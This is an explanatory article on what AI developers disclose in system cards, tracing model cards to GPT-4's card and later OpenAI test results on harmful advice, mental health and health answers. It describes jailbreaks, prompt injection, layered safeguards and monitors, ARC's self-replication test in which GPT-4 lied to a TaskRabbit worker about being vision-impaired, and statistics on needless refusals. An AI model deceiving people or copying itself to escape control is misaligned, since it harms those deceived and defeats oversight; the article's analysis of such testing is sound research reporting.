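# What developers disclose about risks and training in model system cards

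## What is a system card?

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, which risks the developer found and what the developer did about them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, publish system cards for their frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. People outside the companies rely heavily on these cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI developers are based on public information and publicly available products, although the results affect users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

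### How a model reaches the public

Most system cards describe a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can now also write code or operate other software. A model's predictions depend on a vast set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets in two stages. In the first stage, pre-training, a training program feeds the model passages from a very large collection of text and other data, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. After many repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming skills, along with much of the false or dangerous material in the collection.

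Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. For GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, OpenAI had people compare the model's answers, then trained it further towards the kind they preferred. Newer models also learn to reason at length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, teaches such models to produce a long "chain of thought" before they answer. During post-training, developers also teach the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

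Refusals sometimes fail, so developers put further safeguards around the finished model. For Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a fast classifier scans every conversation for content about biology, chemistry or hacking. A second model checks flagged content more carefully and blocks the reply if it falls into a forbidden category. A separate monitor looks for signs that Astra is exceeding the user's instructions, and in many products it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI also restricts or bans suspicious accounts and reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology help for users it has vetted.

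Before releasing a model, developers red-team it, which means they deliberately try to make it behave harmfully so that they can find and fix its faults. A tester may look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, or try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page to see whether a model that reads them follows them. OpenAI let its own testers of Astra read the chain of thought and the internal policies behind the filters, which ordinary attackers can't see. It also used other language models to search automatically for new jailbreaks. One measured part of that search used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the target model's share. Four private organisations tested through a special interface that showed which layer had blocked an attempt, and OpenAI asked them for their attack records so that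 it could reproduce and fix the problems they found.

The developer writes the card at the end of this process and publishes it at release, usually with summaries of tests by outside bodies. Much of the evidence is therefore older than the card, and some of it comes from a slightly different version of the model. For example, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to probe it that same month, and published the card about seven months later, in March 2023.

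### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of whom worked at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were thinking mostly of models that did one narrow job, such as detecting faces, and they most wanted to expose uneven performance. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only once the systems were in use.

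The card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine fields. The first six are model details (who built the model, when, which version and type), intended use, including uses that are out of scope, factors that might change performance, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph, metrics, evaluation data, and training data. The last three are quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The analyses are central. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. In their worked example, a program for detecting smiles, predictions that an older man was smiling were wrong much more often than for other groups. Their second example, a program that scores online comments for toxicity, did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in its first version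 and much better in a later one. They concluded that each new release needs an updated card.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes cards for a wide range of readers, including engineers choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted as much detail about training data as about evaluation data, but they accepted that training data might be proprietary or subject to a non-disclosure agreement. In that case they asked for basic facts, such as how different groups were distributed in the data. They also did not want the model details field to force anyone to "reveal proprietary training techniques". Their own toxicity card used the exception for training data, with an entry that begins with the word "Proprietary" and then briefly describes the sources and labels. The founding paper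 therefore gives some support to developers who keep their data secret today, though it also set a minimum for what they should disclose.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) made a companion proposal for documenting data. It borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset records its purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues suggested attaching datasheets to model cards, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

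Both ideas caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that model cards are used on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. However, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) report in *Blueprints of Trust* that documentation is incomplete for over half of the repositories there.

Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shifted the subject of the card from a single model to a whole system. Instagram's Equity team, which had already introduced model cards, piloted a card for the system that ranks a user's feed. The parties it consulted had stressed that the effect of a model's output depends on which product uses it, which other models take it as input and what policy action follows. Popular Science's *Meta’s new ‘system cards’ make Instagram’s AI algorithm a little less mysterious* explained that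 one image classifier may label the contents of a picture, catch harmful posts and also feed recommendations. The intended readers changed too. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), referred to "everyday users" who find it hard to see how and why AI operates. Meta later published 22 such cards for the recommender systems of Facebook and Instagram.

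OpenAI used the same name for a document very different from a guide to one's Instagram feed. The card it published with GPT-4 is a risk assessment by specialists that covers twelve areas of concern. In a footnote, OpenAI credits model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that it used the word "system" because it often took the system as its unit of analysis, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

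### What "system" added to "model"

Sidhpurwala and colleagues make the common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs a car around it to go anywhere. For a chatbot, the rest of the car includes the interface, input and output filters, monitoring, terms of use and limits on who can access what. A pure model card has no obvious place for these parts. Yet they largely determine whether people who would misuse the model's dangerous abilities can reach them, so a risk assessment that left them out would not describe the product customers use.

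Because a system card covers more than the model, its test results can be ambiguous. A test can measure the model alone or the model with its safeguards, and the results may differ a great deal. OpenAI reports both kinds in the Astra card. It ran its benchmark of difficult harmful requests and its standard jailbreak tests on the model alone, while the red teaming of the biology and cybersecurity safeguards tested the model and its defences together. For the most advanced biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version to find out what the model can do when it does not refuse. A poor score for the model alone does not necessarily mean that a ChatGPT user would receive the harmful answer, and a good score for the protected system is little evidence of what a thief who copied the parameters could do with them.

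Developers have never settled on one name for system cards, so a document's contents are a better guide to what it is than its title. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and both contain much the same kind of information as the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still uses the older name, "model card", for some narrow tools. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, next to system cards for its general products.

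### The layout of a current card

The GPT-6 Astra card is a web page with 99 figures and 36 tables, a long way from the one or two pages of 2018. In order, it contains:

- a change log, with six dated entries by September 29, 2026, among them corrected health scores and a rewritten section;
- a safety overview, in seven numbered points;
- data and training, in three short paragraphs;
- internal deployment: the controls OpenAI placed on Astra inside the company before release;
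- harmful requests, under the heading "Model Safety", with separate tests for users under 18, for images and for tasks in which the model acts through other software;
- robustness, meaning resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection;
- health and hallucinations, two sections on medical answers, mental health conversations and factual errors;
- alignment: whether the model respects restrictions, reports honestly on its own work and stays within its task;
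- monitorability: whether an overseer could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions;
- capability thresholds, under the heading "Preparedness", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, followed by the safeguards and the red teaming;
- appendices on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, with the references at the end.

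The nine-field card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 arranged results by groups of people, whereas OpenAI arranges them by type of hazard. Intended use, once the second field, has no section of its own in the Astra card. That is understandable for a model that people use for almost anything, but it removes the standard for judging performance that the original cards were supposed to use.

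### The documents around the card

Developers publish several other papers about the same models, and readers easily confuse them with the system card. One is the safety framework, a standing policy that covers all of a developer's models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and the safeguards each requires. One of its two tests for Critical in cybersecurity is whether a model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them. Each system card gives OpenAI's judgement of whether a particular model meets these thresholds.

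A risk report is an argument about how likely serious harm is, given what the models can do and the protections in place, and why the developer considers that risk acceptable. A system card may contain parts of such an argument, but it mostly reports test results. Some of the reasoning stays private. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that would help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on the internal report when they judged the safeguards sufficient for launch.

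The public summary of training content is a different kind of document from a system card, because European Union law requires it and it covers only a model's training data.

An addendum extends an existing card to a new version or product. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra, a later model, in an addendum to the Astra card, and issued a dated update to the GPT-6 Luna card in October 2026. It added Sol, Luna and dots to the Astra card itself as appendices, weeks after the card was first published. Readers may therefore have to read two documents to learn what OpenAI disclosed about one model, and citations of the Astra card need to include the date of the version read.

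## Which risks did the GPT-4 system card name?

Many of the risks that developers report today already appear in the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. Although current models are far more capable than GPT-4, this overlap makes the card the obvious baseline for judging later ones.

The card came attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). There the company wrote that GPT-4 carries the same kinds of risk as smaller language models, among them harmful advice, buggy code and inaccurate information, and that its greater abilities open up new ones. The card lists twelve categories:

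- hallucinations: the model makes up false or nonsensical statements;
- harmful content: it produces hate speech, encouragement to self-harm or material useful for planning violence;
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service: it repeats stereotypes, feeds into unfair decisions about who gets opportunities or resources, or works worse for some groups;
- disinformation and influence operations: people use it to write persuasive content that is meant to mislead;
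- proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons: it helps someone develop or acquire weapons, above all nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical ones;
- privacy: it helps someone identify a private individual by piecing together scattered information;
- cybersecurity: it makes some steps of a computer attack cheaper, such as drafting phishing emails;
- potential for risky emergent behaviours: a more powerful model turns out to be able to follow long-term plans or gather power and resources;
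- interactions with other systems: dangers appear only once the model has tools, or once many organisations rely on it at the same time;
- economic impacts: it displaces workers, lowers wages or widens inequality;
- acceleration: its release speeds up a race between AI developers;
- overreliance: people trust it too much and stop checking its work.

OpenAI noted that these categories overlap and did not present them as an ideal classification. For example, a false medical claim is a hallucination, and if a user acts on it, that is also overreliance. The card covers neither GPT-4's ability to read images nor custom fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further for their own purposes.

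### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release. They worked in fields such as fairness, cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, economics, law and healthcare. OpenAI first guessed which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test them, added safeguards and then repeated the process.

Most of the findings concern two versions of the model. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had minimal safety training. GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public, had further training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI didn't use the raw pre-trained model for this comparison because the experts found it hard to work with. The card's descriptions of risks are often about GPT-4-early, so some of its most alarming passages concern a version with few of the final protections. The experts also tested earlier versions of GPT-4-launch whose safeguards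 were unfinished. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of GPT-4-launch on March 10, 2023, four days before the release.

OpenAI also built automated tests for content that its policies forbid, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm or crime. Each test uses prompts designed to draw out one kind of content, and classifiers and human reviewers judge the model's answers. These tests let OpenAI quickly compare successive versions during training, which would have been impractical with 50 experts.

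OpenAI acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience. It thought their backgrounds had probably influenced how they probed the model's politics and values, and led them to focus on risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. OpenAI also designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. Both the experts and the safeguards could therefore have missed failures in other languages.

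### Hallucinations

OpenAI measured two kinds of hallucination. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently makes a false claim about the world. In a closed-domain hallucination, the model is told to use only a given text but adds something that isn't in it, such as an invented detail in a summary. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

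The two improvements came from different training data. For open-domain errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4 generate the data. The model answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, repeating the cycle up to five times if necessary. OpenAI then used pairs of original and corrected answers to train the reward model, the program that scores answers during post-training.

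These are large gains, but OpenAI designed both tests, and the card gives only the differences between the models' scores. TruthfulQA, a public test that offers common misconceptions as tempting wrong answers, gives a better idea of the absolute level. OpenAI reports that its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on that test from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

OpenAI pointed out that a more truthful model can also be more dangerous when it errs, because users who have seen it get familiar subjects right will trust it on unfamiliar ones. The technical report contains a related result that the card leaves out. Before post-training, GPT-4's stated probabilities almost perfectly matched its success rate on a set of multiple-choice questions. Post-training greatly improved its TruthfulQA score but made its confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, raising the average mismatch,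 by OpenAI's measure, from 0.007 to 0.074.

### Harmful advice

The GPT-4 system card gives examples of harmful requests that GPT-4-early would answer, including requests for help with mass violence, making a dangerous chemical at home, buying unlicensed guns, hiding self-harm and laundering money. OpenAI focused on content that could do harm in any context, because some content, such as a violent threat, may be acceptable in a novel but not in a chatbot for children.

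After training on human ratings, GPT-4 still misbehaved where the instructions to the raters had been vague, and it also refused harmless requests. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, in which a copy of GPT-4 read an answer together with a written rubric and classified it as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe reply. Training then rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, to teach GPT-4 the boundary between them.

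OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings that tend to draw out abusive text, GPT-4 produced toxic continuations 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% fall is relative, so nearly a fifth of the earlier rate remains. OpenAI acknowledged that it cherry-picked the card's before-and-after examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they are weak evidence of how often either version fails. In one of them, GPT-4-launch still produces a sentence hostile to Jews in what otherwise reads like an objection to the request.

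OpenAI described its safeguards as "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle". Jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4-launch. One of the most effective assigned the model a hateful persona through the system message, the standing instruction that a business gives the model before a user's first question. OpenAI also warned that the underlying model keeps its harmful abilities after safety training, and that further fine-tuning can change how it behaves.

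OpenAI later added another weakness to the card. GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English. The passage mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released after GPT-4, so the version now online differs from the March 2023 card.

### Bias

The testers mostly studied harms of representation, meaning stereotyped or demeaning portrayals. Some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. When asked neutrally who was getting married, GPT-4-early invented couples of a man and a woman. GPT-4-launch replied that it couldn't provide information about individuals, which avoided the bias but left the question unanswered. GPT-4-launch still wrote a program that rated attractiveness by race and gender when asked, but added a caveat. OpenAI said such caveats may not be enough to discourage unsafe use.

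Refusals are an imperfect remedy for bias because they can be biased themselves. For example, a model might refuse to write insults about one group but agree to write them about another. OpenAI cautioned that refusals could also give a false sense of assurance. It also warned that, in the longer term, models could entrench particular worldviews and make them harder to challenge as people come to rely on AI for learning and research.

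OpenAI did not focus on harms of allocation, such as unfair decisions about who gets a job or a benefit. It pointed to its usage policies, which prohibited high-risk government uses such as policing and migration decisions, as well as legal and health advice. The card recommends careful testing across groups but gives no test results for uses such as sorting job applications.

On quality of service, the card refers readers to the technical report, which reports scores by language. OpenAI machine-translated a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects and found that GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 62.0% in Telugu. Bad translations may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4 probably worked noticeably worse for Telugu speakers. OpenAI published no comparable breakdown by sex, age or ethnicity, the kind of result central to the 2018 model card.

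### Economic impacts

OpenAI expected GPT-4 or its successors to automate some jobs and displace workers, and eventually to affect work that requires years of training, such as legal services. Wages could fall because workers would be competing with a cheap model. OpenAI noted that automation has historically increased inequality, and that this could happen again if some groups get the new tools later than others or benefit less from them. The company also cited studies in which earlier models helped people with call-centre work, writing and programming, and accepted that such help could make workers more satisfied with their jobs.

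The system card's argument about entrenched firms is more specific to chatbots. A search engine returns a page of competing results, while ChatGPT showed one answer at a time. With its randomness setting at zero, GPT-4 would name a single best bagel shop in New York. Its knowledge also mostly stopped at September 2021, so a shop that opened later would rarely come up. If millions of people take such recommendations, established businesses gain an advantage unrelated to quality.

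All of this is reasoning backed by other people's research. The card contains no study of GPT-4's effect on anyone's job, which is understandable for a document published on release day. OpenAI said it was investing in experiments on workers' performance, surveys of users and firms, and access for outside researchers. The closest evidence it had was GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, though passing the exam is a long way from doing a lawyer's job. OpenAI placed that score in roughly the top 10% of human test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

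### Acceleration

Acceleration differs from the other eleven risks because it comes from the decision to release a model, regardless of what the model does afterwards. OpenAI feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward the arrival of more powerful AI. A developer can't reduce this risk by training the model to refuse requests, only by changing when and how it releases the model. OpenAI said this concern was one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

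To study acceleration risk, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and commercialisation of the release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would publicising the launch more quietly than that of GPT-3. OpenAI also studied international stability and concluded that GPT-4 would affect it mainly by increasing demand for rival products in other countries.

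OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. It partly addressed the advice on publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has limited effect when a model has striking new abilities that anyone can try. The card doesn't address the advice to delay, and it omits the forecasters' probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected waiting to make a large or trivial difference. OpenAI called the method experimental, but the exercise was still unusual because the company had asked whether its own launch was a hazard and published an answer that didn't favour its schedule. Competition between developers was also one of its two stated reasons for not describing how it had trained GPT-4.

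### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The most speculative test in the card came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose evaluation team later became METR. The test grew out of a theoretical worry that a sufficiently capable system might seek power without being asked to, because having more resources and not being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal. ARC tested one concrete form of this, whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help.

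ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. According to OpenAI, the program ran on a rented server, with a little money and an account for using a language model. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating, and OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

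The card briefly describes an episode that became famous. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. GPT-4 reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and claims to have a vision impairment. The worker then provides the solution.

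GPT-4 looks much less resourceful in the full record, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. The model was told in its instructions that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It was also given a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card. A researcher operated a web browser for it. When GPT-4 reached a CAPTCHA at the login page, it planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher deleted that plan and inserted a hint that the worker could help. GPT-4 then got the answers and left the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the run.

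GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie itself, since nothing in the published instructions told it to deny being a machine. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that the model could deceive a person to reach an assigned goal, but poor evidence that it could plan independently, because humans had supplied the goal, the method and the crucial hint.

The card says the wider test was also limited, because ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at problem-solving. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement about GPT-4-launch would require ARC to repeat the experiments with that version and with its own fine-tuning.

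ARC's team did the first half of this later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of four AI agents on twelve tasks, nearly all of them easier than real replication. The agents solved only the easiest, such as finding a password in a file. The strongest agent, built on the released GPT-4, completed four tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4-early with almost the same supporting program completed one. ARC Evals drew attention to this gap because OpenAI had given the released version extra training to be helpful and harmless, without intending to make it better at replicating. The tests behind the card therefore probably understated what the public version could do, although both versions remained far from the danger point.

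Kinniment and colleagues also warned that these results offered little assurance about the next generation of models, and they were right to be cautious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. By October 2026, Anthropic had found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

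### Which risks did OpenAI measure?

Only hallucinations and harmful content came with scores that compare GPT-4 with its predecessor, and every one of those scores in the card shows an improvement. For most of the other categories, the evidence is what experts saw when they tried the model:

- On weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 saved them time, in some cases several hours, without loss of accuracy. Its longer answers were more often wrong, however, and many were too vague to use.
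- On cybersecurity, outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploit them.
- On interactions with other systems, one tester gave GPT-4 chemistry and search tools and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug.
- On disinformation, testers judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. Most of the supporting studies that OpenAI cited were about GPT-3.
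- On privacy, the card has an example in which the model links a university email address to a phone number through the area code, but no success rate.

The card also reports a clear outcome but no score for ARC's replication test. OpenAI collected forecasts about acceleration but did not publish the numbers. The card offers only discussion of economic impacts and overreliance, apart from a mention of "early studies" suggesting that GPT-4's cautious phrasing might lead users to trust it more.

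The card gives numbers for some risks and not others because some are easier to test. A classifier can mark a single answer as hateful or false, and a developer can then train the model to give fewer such answers. Nobody can detect a fall in wages or a race between companies by reading one answer. The lack of a number for these risks doesn't mean they are smaller. OpenAI ended the card by calling for more research on several of them, starting with the economic effects of automation.

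## What do current cards say about harmful advice?

Since the GPT-4 card, OpenAI has made its tests of harmful advice much harder and added tests for harms it did not score in 2023, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These harms can build up over a long conversation, so a test of a single answer may miss them.

### How OpenAI scores an answer

OpenAI's main test of harmful advice, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. Recent models had come close to full marks on the company's older tests, so it built the new benchmarks around situations that its existing models were handling badly. In OpenAI's August update card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the categories are violent crime, nonviolent crime, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content and sexual content involving minors.

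The model answers each prompt without its outer safeguards, and a language model grader then checks the answer against OpenAI's policies. The safe completion rate is the share of answers that pass. The test doesn't require a refusal, so a model can pass by declining the dangerous part of a request and helping with the rest. When the model operates other software, the grader checks the model's actions as well as its text.

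A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so OpenAI also measures over-refusal. It gives the model legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misread subjects and counts how often the model refuses them.

The Astra card gives numbers for both measures in its biology refusal test. "Dual-use" prompts ask for knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications. OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, for comparison.

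| Prompts | What counts as a pass | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answer | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe answer | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | No needless refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

For every thousand severe biology prompts, Astra would give about 2 unsafe answers and GPT-5.6 Sol about 57. But Astra would needlessly refuse more harmless biology prompts, about 22 per thousand compared with 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

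That trade-off is easy to miss in the card's overview, where OpenAI calls Astra a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it handles harmful requests better without becoming less helpful on harmless ones. The claim refers to a chart covering harmful and legitimate requests in general, and it may well be true there, but it doesn't hold for biology. SecureBio, an outside tester, found the same pattern when it tested the models with safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but let through only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI may reasonably accept more needless refusals in biology, where one bad answer could do serious harm.

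### Why the error rates do not show how often harm occurs

OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic". It chose difficult prompts and ran the model without its outer defences, both of which raise the failure rate. The tests also don't measure how often people send such prompts, so the scores alone can't establish how often the model fails in real use. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a forbidden answer to 6.6% of the hard self-harm prompts. If one conversation in 10,000 were that hard, the model would fail in about 7 conversations per million; if one in 100 were, it would fail in about 660. Even the lower rate could affect many people if the product is widely used.

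Comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute rates, but they tend to favor the new model. A developer that tests a new model on failures collected from its old ones will usually see an improvement, even if the new model has different faults that nobody has collected yet. The Astra card's jailbreak results are an extreme case. On prompts seeking help with severe violence, Astra resisted 98.3% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 48.3%. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to do badly because it had instructed other models to write attacks that would defeat them. The result is still good evidence that Astra resists known attacks. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist one attacker's methods.

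Some of the test sets also seem to be small. In the August card, every score for extremism is 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943. These match 48, 49 and 50 out of 53, so the set may contain only 53 prompts, and the best and worst models may differ by only two answers. OpenAI reasonably treats differences of this size as statistically insignificant.

Scores from different OpenAI cards are not generally comparable, because OpenAI keeps changing the prompts, graders and policies behind them. Readers therefore can't track progress on self-harm over several years just by comparing the scores in each card.

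### Distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI added tests for psychological harm in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 27, 2025). Earlier that month, it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update ChatGPT's default model to recognise users in distress, respond with care and direct them to help from other people. OpenAI said it had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%.

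The addendum compares the August 15 model with the October 3 update and introduces two tests. "Emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. "Mental health" covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The table shows the share of answers that OpenAI's graders found acceptable and the drop in failures, calculated from the two models' scores.

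| Test | August 15 | October 3 | Drop in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

None of these drops falls between 65% and 80%, so OpenAI's headline range must come from another measurement or way of combining results. The addendum doesn't explain the calculation and links to a blog post for more information. The table is therefore separate evidence of improvement and can't be used to check that range.

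The gains on the new tests are too large to dismiss, but the starting scores were low partly because OpenAI built both tests around conversations where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. The mental health score of 27.3% therefore does not measure how often ChatGPT responded well across all conversations with psychotic users in August 2025.

The addendum includes no measure of over-refusal. This is a gap for this kind of conversation, because a model that answered every sad message with a hotline number and changed the subject might break no policy and still be useless to someone who wanted to talk. Clinicians were involved in the update, which gives some reason to hope that it avoided this problem, but the published scores measure only whether an answer contained forbidden content.

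OpenAI later began testing whole conversations. A simulated user, designed to be realistic and difficult, responds to the model's replies, so the conversation can drift in ways that a fixed script would not. The grader checks each of the model's replies. This should catch a model that starts well but gradually yields to the user, for instance by agreeing a little more with a delusion each time.

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the simulated self-harm conversations stayed within policy 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. This meant that the share of replies outside policy had tripled. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression but said its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said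 it would investigate the discrepancy.

Online results are closer to what users experience, so OpenAI had some reason to give them weight. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are probably a small fraction of ordinary use, so an experiment could easily miss a change in them. OpenAI gave no figures from the online experiments alongside the simulation scores, so readers can't judge how large an increase the experiments could have detected.

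The simulation score also counts individual replies rather than whole conversations, and a single bad reply may be enough to do harm. If 90.1% of replies were safe and failures occurred at random, only about 35% of ten-reply conversations would have no bad replies. Failures probably cluster in the hardest conversations, which would make that share higher. Even so, a score per conversation would be more useful to a worried parent than a score per reply.

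OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. The company also tested Astra on conversations in which only the messages taken together reveal that the user may be planning suicide or violence. It ran some of these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on every set. The following month, OpenAI added another test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

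### Wrong health information

Health advice needs a different kind of test because an answer may be harmful without breaking any rule, either because it is wrong or because it leaves out the symptom that should send someone to hospital. OpenAI uses HealthBench, a public test that scores answers against a rubric, and HealthBench Professional, a version for questions that clinicians might ask.

Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Astra scored 68.2 out of 100 on the professional version, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score by about 3.5 points to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment.

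The points missing from a score of 64.7 may reflect dangerous mistakes or merely absent detail. The total doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't mean that about a third of the answers were wrong. For example, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, scored 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general HealthBench test. OpenAI linked the fall to answers that were about 45% shorter and covered fewer of the details in the rubric. It is hard to tell from the score whether a patient would be worse off with the shorter answer.

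OpenAI measures false claims more directly in its hallucination tests. For the August card, it used difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones, and had a grading model with web access check the answers for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. For Astra, OpenAI used conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing mistakes, and Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results are relative improvements on hard cases, so a patient can't use them to estimate how likely the next answer is to be wrong.

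### Users under 18

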